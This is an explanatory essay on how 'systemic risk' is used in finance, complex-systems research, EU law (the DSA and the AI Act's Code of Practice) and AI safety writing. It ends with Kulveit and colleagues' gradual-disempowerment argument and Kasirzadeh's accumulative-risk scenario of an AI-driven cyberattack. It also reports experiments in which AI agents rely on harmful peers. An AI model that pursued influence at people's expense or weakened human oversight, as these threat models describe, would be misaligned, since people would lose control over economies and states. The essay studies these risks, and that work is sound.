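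In the example, B fails only if A's creditors lose more than 60% of what A owes them. Kaufman and Scott report that losses at large American banks rarely exceeded 10% of assets, even at the height of the banking crises of the 1980s. Zero recovery is a very harsh assumption compared with these figures.

But the congressional calculation covered direct losses and left out what frightened depositors might have done. Kaufman and Scott were also writing before the insurer AIG ran into trouble in 2008. In a policy note based on their report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues recall that AIG had become highly connected and that even its contractual partners couldn't see most of its exposures. When AIG began to struggle, those partners rushed to close their positions.

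### What complex systems research adds

The term has spread well beyond finance. Limn's *Introduction* to an issue on systemic risk mentions internet security, supply chains and critical infrastructure. Researchers in these areas often draw on the study of complex systems, which have many parts that react to one another.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected, even if they are rare, in systems with two properties. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't foresee. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so a small fault can spread before anyone can intervene. The interlocking train schedules of 1914, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as an example of a structural problem, were tightly coupled.

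Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies social systems, extended this kind of argument to global networks in *Globally Networked Risks and How to Respond* (2013). He argued that strongly connected systems can become unstable without an outside shock, even when the people in charge are skilled and well informed. This resembles the claim that structural risks don't require incompetence or malice, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasise people's incentives, while Helbing emphasises how strongly people's actions affect one another.

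*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defines emergence as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody could deduce from the parts separately. Much emergent behaviour involves feedback, in which the state of the whole system affects its parts and the parts then change the whole. Reinforcing feedback drives a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others. A mixture of reinforcing and inhibiting feedback can keep a system in balance.

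Feedback can also produce a tipping point, a threshold at which a small change shifts the entire system. Darius and colleagues describe an experiment by Ashery and others in which copies of a language model had to agree on names for things and gradually settled on shared conventions. Adding another dissenter to a minority that used a different convention made little difference until the minority reached a critical size, and then the whole population switched to its convention.

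The four banks are much simpler because they only pay or default, so anyone with a full list of their debts and capital could calculate which would fail. Real banks would respond to A's failure by calling in loans, selling assets and refusing to lend, and each response would change the list. In a complex system, better data about the parts may therefore not be enough to predict a collapse. This is presumably why the International Risk Governance Center relies less on prediction in its 2018 guidelines on systemic risks. According to Hacker and colleagues, the guidelines recommend self-organisation, repeated adaptation and better preparation for shocks.

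But the wider concept is harder to measure. A bank's losses and capital are both amounts of money, so a regulator can compare them. Nobody has a similar way to calculate how much people can distrust a public institution before they stop cooperating with it.

### AI in the financial system

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their December 2025 report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee. They use the finance sense of systemic risk and ask whether AI could amplify its existing sources or create new ones. They name five sources:

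- Liquidity mismatch, because banks lend for years the money that depositors can withdraw at any time.
- Common exposure.
- Interconnectedness, which makes contagion possible.
- Lack of substitutes for a critical service. One example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (the report gives 2025).
- Leverage, or heavy reliance on borrowed money, which intensifies both booms and busts.

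Cecchetti and colleagues then compare these five sources with eleven existing features of AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems contributes to all five, while the concentration of AI providers and the uniformity of models each contribute to four. They warn that a feature linked to two sources could be worse than one linked to four, so these counts don't measure danger.

The clearest case of common exposure is uniformity, where many institutions rely on the same model. A flaw in the model or a corrupted data update could make them all fail at once. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that traditional stress tests, which use tables of what banks owe each other, don't capture this well. A supervisor could know every debt between A, B, C and D without knowing that all four used the same model to decide which borrowers were safe.

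Herding in finance is older than AI. Cecchetti and colleagues note that people in finance learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. They claim that AI could make this herding worse.

AI could also cause runs. People may trust a model too much while it performs well and then abandon it abruptly when they discover an error. If thousands of investors have followed the model's advice, they may all try to sell at once. AI's speed would leave less time to stop such a run. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. Cecchetti and colleagues say that flash crashes have so far done limited damage and prices have recovered quickly, but they worry that AI could spread such rapid reactions to other parts of the financial system.

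Much of this is still a forecast. According to surveys cited in the policy note by Cecchetti and colleagues, banks most often use AI for tasks such as customer support and fraud detection, and asset managers use it mainly to support human decisions. Neither use is close to a market full of machines that trade the same way. Cecchetti and colleagues call their list of AI features speculative and incomplete. They also stress that many of the risks come from choices about how to use AI, not from the technology itself.

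Their proposals include raising or otherwise adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, and making wider use of circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. They also want AI providers to have "skin in the game", so that providers lose money when their products cause losses.

Cecchetti and colleagues write in the policy note that adjusting existing tools is probably enough, but also that model uniformity and the concentration of providers may require fundamental changes to the current framework. The second claim seems more convincing for uniformity, because more capital would help each bank survive a shared model's bad decision but wouldn't stop all the banks from making it on the same day.

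### AI agents that interact

Darius and colleagues write about groups of AI agents in any field, including finance. They trace the term "systemic risk" to the possible collapse of a financial system or market, but their own definition is broader. It covers risks from events that significantly impair a sociotechnical system or a large part of it, and from events that may seriously damage "social values, assets or goods". A system can therefore pose a systemic risk without breaking down. They also include slow changes, such as increasing polarisation on social media.

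They identify seventeen risks from published experiments and two imagined scenarios. In one scenario, AI agents buy, sell and store power for households on an electricity network. Agents that respond to the same prices could all act alike and make the market unstable, as traders do in a financial panic. This could cause a blackout.

Another of the seventeen is "strong coupling", in which agents trust and rely on one another even when some of them are doing harm. Darius and colleagues distinguish this from cases where agents independently reach the same bad decision, which is roughly the difference between contagion and common exposure. They also warn that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. In one set of experiments, researchers couldn't predict the behaviour of a group of language models by combining the results of testing each model alone.

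The evidence for particular risks is uneven. In a 2024 simulation, agents built on fifteen language models had to share a resource without exhausting it, much like the herders on Schwarcz's pasture. Only the most advanced models had any success, and the best survival rate was below 54%. The simulation shows that the problem can arise among AI agents, but the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now well out of date. The evidence that too little communication is a systemic risk comes partly from pairs of simple agents that got in each other's way in a grid world, a far smaller failure than the collapse of a society's institutions. Darius and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and do not estimate how likely any of the seventeen risks are.

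### Unjust systems and unequal losses

In the other imagined scenario, one public agency's AI agent wrongly labels a welfare claimant "high-risk", and agents at other agencies adopt the label. Officials then investigate people with the label more often, so they find more infractions among them, which seems to confirm the label. Darius and colleagues write that such feedback can lock a system into a "discriminatory balanced state". They draw partly on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods.

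In the scenario, people eventually lose trust in the agencies and withdraw from them. Suppose instead that they had no alternative and kept applying. The agencies would keep working, most people would be paid on time, and the same groups would remain under suspicion for decades. Darius and colleagues would count this as a systemic risk because it damages social values. It wouldn't meet Kaufman and Scott's definition, because nothing has broken down, and a regulator who cared only about stability might even consider it a success.

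The finance definitions also don't specify who pays when a system collapses. Cecchetti and colleagues explain that a bank's owners can't lose more than they invested, while deposit insurance and government rescues absorb some of the other losses. Owners and managers therefore have an incentive to take more risk than is good for society.

The customers of failed banks may not suffer equally either. In the four-bank example, B's customers might be large companies with accounts elsewhere, while C might be the only lender in a poor town. Saving C would then matter far more to the people affected than saving B, even though each failure adds one to the count of failed banks.

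## What does "systemic risk" mean in European law and official AI reports?

European lawmakers took "systemic risk" from financial regulation and now use it in two laws about digital technology. The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses it for many kinds of harm that large online platforms can cause or spread, while the AI Act uses it for a much smaller group of risks, those specific to the most capable AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase in a third way. None of these three meanings requires a system to break down.

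### The Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates online services such as marketplaces, social networks and search engines. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Article 34 requires their providers to assess "systemic risks in the Union" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

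The Act never defines the term. Instead, the adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2022) lists four kinds of systemic risk that every assessment must include:

- The spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or offers of counterfeit goods.
- Negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination.
- Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security.
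- Negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The list doesn't define when a risk becomes systemic. If one seller offers a counterfeit toy to fifty people, the offer is illegal content, but few people would call it a systemic risk. Two of the law's recitals, which are passages explaining its purpose, give some guidance but no threshold. Recital 80 mentions illegal content that may spread "rapidly and widely" through accounts with a large reach. Recital 79 suggests that providers consider how many people a harm could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to repair.

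The list also covers harm that occurs without any system breaking down, which Kaufman and Scott's definition does not. If a social network's algorithm showed advertisements for well-paid jobs mainly to men, the network would have to examine the effect, because Article 34 names non-discrimination.

Many of the causes of systemic risk that providers must examine under the DSA are their own design choices, such as how they recommend content, select advertisements and moderate posts. A company can change these by itself, so the DSA's systemic risks often differ from structural risks, which one company's restraint does little to reduce.

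Hacker and colleagues summarise several criticisms of this approach. It is unclear whether providers should assess a single recommendation algorithm, the whole platform or the wider digital world. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can give incompatible accounts of the same risk, and regulators and platforms have no principled way to choose between them.

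An open list makes it easy to collect risks but gives little help in ranking them, and official reporting hasn't solved this. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the Commission and national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, mentions child sexual abuse material, dangerous toys and the addictive use of social media. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a "descriptive compilation of outputs" that doesn't deliver the DSA's risk-based approach.

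### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(65) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a systemic risk as one that meets three conditions.

First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers. Hacker and colleagues call this a "vertical" spread, and contrast it with the "horizontal" spread of content among a platform's users.

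Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever someone releases a more capable model.

These conditions produce very different results from the finance definitions. Suppose every bank in a country uses the same small program to score borrowers, and a flaw in it could ruin them all. This is a clear case of common exposure, but the program can do only one thing, so it isn't a general-purpose model and the risk isn't systemic under the AI Act. European regulators do see a systemic risk in a new model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, even though that danger doesn't depend on links between institutions.

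### Which models count

Article 51 classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models that have high-impact capabilities.

The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years for this, while 10,000 such chips would need about twelve days. A developer has to buy or reserve that much computing power in advance, so it usually knows early that its model will exceed the threshold. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes this point and gives the provider two weeks to notify the authorities once it knows.

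A provider can contest the result. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it must show, based on the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk. This suggests that high capability alone isn't quite enough to make a model a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue for the same reading, pointing out that one of the most advanced models might still pose no such risk if it had near-perfect safeguards. But since the guidelines refer to capabilities, it is uncertain whether good safeguards would persuade the Commission.

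Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. Hacker and colleagues worry that the threshold misses smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and includes large models that hardly anyone uses. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating models below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider, including the size of the model, the training data and the number of users. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive. The phrase "an impact equivalent" suggests that a modest model with a huge number of users might qualify. But Article 3 still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is unclear how far the Commission could go.

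### The Code of Practice

Providers of these models must evaluate them, identify and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act leaves the details open, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. On its page *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission tells providers they can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply. The Act's definition of systemic risk has three conditions, but on this page the Commission describes systemic risks only as "risks from the most advanced models".

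Under the chapter, a company must always assess four "specified" risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.
- Cyber offence, such as help with breaking into computer networks.
- Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

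It must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether the result is acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and repeat the process.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it starts from a list in Appendix 1.1 of the code, which covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Discrimination and environmental damage can both come up at this stage, but the company has to decide whether they qualify as systemic risks. According to Hacker and colleagues, the code directs it to consider the three conditions in the Act and further characteristics, such as how quickly a harm develops, whether it compounds and how hard it is to reverse.

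A company can't skip an assessment of biological weapons by arguing that its model probably poses no special danger, because the assessment determines whether it does. But it might never test for discrimination if it concludes at the first step that older models are just as biased and that the risk therefore isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

This arrangement was a compromise. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the drafting over whether "systemic risk" should focus on extreme risks to society or give equal attention to fundamental rights. Rights violations may be more likely to occur soon and may affect many vulnerable people, but including them would have made providers' costs harder to predict. Hacker and colleagues oppose the outcome, so their account of the negotiations is not neutral. But their complaint that the code "sidelines" fundamental rights has some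 support in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, whose *Recital 110* gives the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as an example of systemic risk, alongside major accidents and disruption of critical sectors.

Whether a model discriminates often depends on how people use it. A company that sorts job applications with a language model decides which information to give it and what to do with the ranking. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is addressed to model providers and doesn't regulate every system that other companies build on their models. A developer can test whether its model rates identical CVs differently under male and female names, but it can't test every hiring process that uses the model.

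### A broader concept

Hacker and colleagues want a concept of systemic risk that doesn't depend on how advanced a model is. They drew four dimensions from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and complex systems research. The first is the scale of the harm. The second is whether the harm is collective, meaning that it exceeds the sum of what each person suffers, as when people stop trusting any source of news. The third is whether the harm may be irreversible, and the fourth is whether complex connections could spread it in ways that nobody can fully predict.

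They also distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise:

| Level | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products depend on one model | The same bias enters hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Different models have similar training data or designs and fail together | Financial firms' models all recommend selling at once |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok, a chatbot, produced sexualised images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X |
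| Model and institution | A public or private institution relies on a model for important decisions | Predictive policing repeats old biases in where officers patrol |

The first two levels are mostly forms of common exposure. The other two depend on organisations outside the AI developer, so testing the model alone could miss the danger. For example, the images on X involved a model that could produce them and a network on which they could spread.

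This framework is closer than the AI Act to the older meaning of systemic risk because it focuses on connections, but it is much less precise. Hacker and colleagues give no numerical threshold for any dimension, and they find all three harms they examine in detail to be systemic. They do exclude isolated errors. When ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, it harmed him seriously, but they would not consider this a systemic risk if such cases remained exceptional.

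### Three readings of "specific"

The word "specific" in Article 3(65) does most to narrow the AI Act's definition, and Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it.

On one reading, a risk counts as systemic only if the whole category it belongs to is specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude nearly every risk, since older models can already help with cyberattacks, disinformation and some steps towards making a weapon.

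On another reading, a risk is specific to advanced models if they make it significantly higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur trying to make a dangerous pathogen succeeds once in 10,000 attempts with an older model and 20 times in 10,000 with the newest one. This kind of risk existed before the newest model, but that model accounts for most of the danger, so the risk would be systemic.

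A third reading requires only that the risk come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if other models have them too. The ability to write text is one such capability, so hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, would easily count.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the second reading prevails as the law stands, though they would prefer a more open formulation. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities, which suggests that systemic risk is a matter of degree. Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. In its guidelines, the Commission also assumes that the capabilities in question are specific or unique to the most advanced models.

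A severe risk therefore doesn't count as systemic if it is equally severe with older models. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification", in which people use image models that are far from the frontier to create fake nude pictures of real people. They also note that a model can lose its status when better ones appear, even if people use it exactly as before. The fixed threshold reduces this problem, because a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train remains above it however good its successors are, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

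Hacker and colleagues also object to the phrase "Union market". If it refers only to commerce, a threat to elections or human dignity counts only to the extent that it costs someone money. They favour a broader reading, in which the market includes the legal order and rights that govern it, and would eventually delete the phrase. The current wording leaves room for their reading, since it allows an impact on the market to result from harm to fundamental rights. The DSA has the same legal basis in the EU treaties but no such condition.

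### Discrimination, hallucinations and the environment

Hacker and colleagues applied both laws and their own framework to three kinds of harm.

| Harm | DSA | AI Act | Their framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Systemic, because Article 34 names non-discrimination | Systemic, although the evidence about advanced models is mixed | Systemic |
| Hallucinations | Systemic in some cases, if a very large platform or search engine uses generative AI | Doubtful | Systemic if widespread |
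| Environmental damage | Arguably systemic, through its effects on health and rights | Systemic, because advanced models use more energy and water | Systemic |

It is hard to show that more advanced models discriminate more. Some training methods have reduced explicit bias in larger models, while one study found that implicit bias seemed to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues therefore rely partly on the argument that people widely use and trust the most advanced models, so the same bias can affect more people.

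Hacker and colleagues argue that hallucinations are difficult to include because newer models produce fewer of them. One study they cite found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long out of date. But if wider use counts for discrimination, it should also count for hallucinations. At those rates, if people asked GPT-4 just 40% more questions than they asked GPT-3.5, they would get slightly more false answers in total. They do allow that advanced models may phrase false answers more convincingly and so cause more harm, but they consider this at best a narrow basis for including hallucinations.

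One could avoid the inconsistency by ignoring wider use in both cases, since popularity isn't a capability and an older model can be popular too. Whether discrimination qualifies would then depend on the mixed evidence about bias, and it might not qualify either.

The environmental case has a different weakness. Training and running the largest models takes a great deal of electricity and water, and climate change certainly affects the European economy. But the emissions come from producing and running the model, regardless of its capabilities. They also don't obviously spread "across the value chain", the third condition in Article 3(65), as a flaw in a model spreads to the products built on it. Hacker and colleagues test environmental damage against the first two conditions but pay little attention to the third.

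### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition makes sense if its purpose is to decide what a few companies must do before they release their newest models. Suppose fifty older models can write a convincing scam email, and anyone can download some of them. If a developer prevents its newest model from writing such emails, scammers will use another. But if only the newest model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, its developer's safeguards could prevent a catastrophe.

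On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, the AI Act thus selects risks that the developers of advanced models are well placed to reduce. Google DeepMind uses "structural risk" for nearly the opposite, harms that no change to one system's safety controls would have prevented. The two categories can overlap, because several companies may have equally capable models and race one another to release them. Still, a lawyer who calls biological weapons a systemic risk and a researcher who calls unemployment one may both distinguish these two kinds of problem but use "systemic" for different kinds.

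There are practical arguments too. A company knows how much computing power it has used, whereas nobody can measure a model's effect on democracy before its release. Other laws also cover some of what the definition excludes. The DSA applies when a very large platform uses the model, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. But Hacker and colleagues point out that many ordinary chatbots don't fall under any of the high-risk uses, so their hallucinations may not be covered by either set of duties.

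Hacker and colleagues accept much of this case. They write that lawmakers may legitimately limit duties to models above a certain level of computing power or capability, to those released after a certain date or to those from larger companies. Such limits can spare small companies, provide a clear rule and direct enforcement towards the most likely sources of risk. They object to presenting the limit as a fact about which models can cause systemic risk. This part of the dispute is largely about wording. If the Act had said "frontier risk" instead, the same companies would have had the same duties, and Hacker and colleagues would have had less reason to object.

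But "specific" also affects which harms those companies must examine, which the concession doesn't cover. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of euros training a model doesn't need the protection a small business does, and it already has a team that tests the model for dangerous capabilities. The reasons for exempting smaller companies therefore don't justify letting this one ignore discrimination. A defender of the narrow definition would need a different argument, for instance that employers and banks are better placed to test for bias in their own decisions, or that a long list of vague duties would distract the company from the worst risks. These are claims about what works, which renaming the risk wouldn't settle.

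### The law in October 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

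The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, did not change the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a version of the text from 27 July 2026, still has the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technological progress makes this necessary, and it can do so without a new law. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would no longer fall under the presumption, although it would be no safer.

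The AI Act and the DSA also overlap. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that manages its risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties for a model built into its service, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can only work if companies assess the model and the platform together. Otherwise, one team may check whether a chatbot produces harmful images and another whether users share them, while nobody examines what happens when the platform recommends the images to millions of people.

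### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has no legal force, and its categories organise evidence for governments. Both editions treat systemic risks as a separate category from malicious use and malfunctions. The systemic risks in the 2025 edition were labour market effects, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. Market concentration is closest to what systemic risk means in finance, because a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt many sectors at once.

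The 2026 edition has only two chapters on systemic risks, one about the labour market and one about human autonomy, because it has a narrower scope and concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. This doesn't mean that the other risks are considered solved.

Neither edition of the report counts any of the Code of Practice's four specified risks as systemic. Both editions put weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. A list of systemic risks from AI based on the code could therefore have nothing in common with one based on the report, even if both lists were accurate.

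Risks to human autonomy go beyond harmful manipulation, in which a person or an AI system influences people in ways that harm them. The chapter on autonomy also covers people who rely on a helpful assistant until they become worse at thinking for themselves. That assistant could pass a safety test, because it would be doing what its users asked.

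## What does "gradual disempowerment" mean?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could slowly and permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and states, because AI would do the work for which these systems now need people. This could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. People have since also used the paper's title for other slow losses, including the loss of individual skills. On this much smaller scale, someone might rely on a helpful assistant until they think less well for themselves.

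### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well a system satisfies what humans want, and apply the word to whole societies as well as to AI systems. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
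3. If the systems needed people less, both kinds of alignment would weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems became increasingly misaligned, humans would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

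The second claim is the most important. Suppose a government orders its army to fire on protesters. A law against such orders is an explicit safeguard. Even without that law, there is an implicit safeguard, because the soldiers may have relatives in the crowd and refuse to shoot. If the government replaces the soldiers with autonomous weapons, the implicit safeguard disappears, although no law has changed. Explicit safeguards can weaken too. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers, and a boycott has little effect if its participants have little money.

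Kulveit and colleagues admit that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their closest example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenues and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states can become less responsive to the public, which supports the argument but doesn't settle it. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. But it also taxes its citizens and needs their labour, so it isn't a good test of what happens when a state needs neither.

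Kulveit and colleagues qualify the first claim in a footnote. They set aside whether today's systems are ethical or just, and they don't claim that these systems satisfy everyone. They count what humans want "individually or collectively", which leaves open whose wishes matter when a landlord and his tenants want different things.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

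| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
| Culture | Human art and customs may flourish, but at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces | People can't understand the culture around them, or AI systems spread ideologies that harm them |
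| States | People still vote, but AI systems shape and carry out most decisions | The state no longer needs its citizens and may treat them as a threat |

In the economy, a relative loss can turn into an absolute one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people receive 90 units of income in an economy of 100. Decades later, the economy has grown to 2,000 units, of which people receive 180 and AI operations receive the rest. People's income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 90% to 9%. If data centres then compete with them for land and energy until necessities cost three times as much, their 180 units will buy only what 60 used to buy. Although the economy is twenty times larger, people are a third poorer than at the start.

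This might not show up in ordinary statistics for a long time. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help their artists produce elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but their cultures are still marginal within modern states. The argument for absolute disempowerment is evolutionary. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, which limits the damage it can do, but this limit would disappear if AI systems could keep the ideology going by themselves.

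Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people without jobs could keep control of the economy by owning the AI systems, because AI labour may be too fast and complex for owners to oversee. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author, compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly had no part in the vast new source of wealth that appeared. The comparison shows that owning the old sources of wealth may not protect anyone's influence, but it doesn't show that humans as a whole can lose theirs, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also human.

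### Why people might not stop it

If AI makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Both pressures are structural causes of gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why the economy, culture and states may not keep each other in check. First, the influence these systems have on each other can work against people as easily as for them. For example, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes.

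Second, a remedy in one system can put more strain on another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would then depend on the government's continued goodwill for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

Third, the same incentives to replace people with AI affect all three systems independently.

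Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues and restricting what AI systems can own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and states have more reason to get around a measure the more value it makes them give up. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### "Systemic" without collapse

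The paper's subtitle is "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development". "Systemic" means that the danger comes from the incentives of large societal systems and the effects these systems have on one another.

This partly resembles systemic risk in finance. If a misaligned economy corrupts the state, the problem spreads from one system to another, as in contagion. If the same competitive pressure affects the economy and the state separately, the problem is closer to common exposure. But in finance the danger is that the system breaks down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". An economy that kept growing as people's role in it shrank wouldn't meet Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk.

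In their argument, the possibility of collapse is even a kind of safeguard, because cruel regimes of the past still needed people and would eventually collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AI-run state could survive without meeting those needs.

The adjective "systemic" matters little here. The version that a leading machine learning conference published later in 2025 omits it from the title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

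### Accumulative existential risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow catastrophe, one that does end in collapse. The usual "decisive" account of AI catastrophe involves one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system destroying humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

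She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. People can hardly tell real news from fake. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with their own crises can't work together. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

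A society with stable markets and trusted news might have a terrible month after the same blackout, then recover. In the story, the blackout is fatal because earlier damage has removed the means of recovery. An investigator who looked only at the cyberattack would miss most of the explanation.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that societies couldn't recover, since most of the disrupted economies did. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, and replies that this complexity is realistic and a reason for better monitoring and simulations. Her reply explains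 why the hypothesis deserves research, but doesn't show how likely such a collapse is.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, and both papers describe a loss that builds up through many small changes. But the warning signs would differ. In her scenario, life gets visibly worse for years before the collapse, while relative disempowerment might come with falling crime, better public services and rapid growth.

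The same change can also reduce risk under one account and increase it under the other. Suppose a country builds power stations and supply chains that AI can repair without human help. The country would then be better able to survive a cyberattack, which on its own would reduce accumulative risk. But by Kulveit and co-authors' argument, the change could increase the danger, because the country would need its people even less.

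Kasirzadeh also has a different aim, which is to connect research on social harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, with research on existential risk. She argues that treating the two as separate is unsound. In her view, some social harms, though not all, could in combination contribute to the end of civilisation, so people who study only one kind of harm may miss the danger.

### Ten ways to understand the phrase

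David Krueger, another of the co-authors, wrote about a year after publication that the phrase had entered the vocabulary of AI safety, but that even he didn't have everything about it clear in his mind. He thinks the paper both introduced a concept and argued that it could happen and be catastrophic, and that people tend to mix up the two. He listed ten ways to think about gradual disempowerment or to argue for it:

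1. People are replacing people with AI, and many AI companies openly aim to automate all human labour.
2. Companies and governments don't care about people for their own sake, and AI will serve goals such as profit and national security better.
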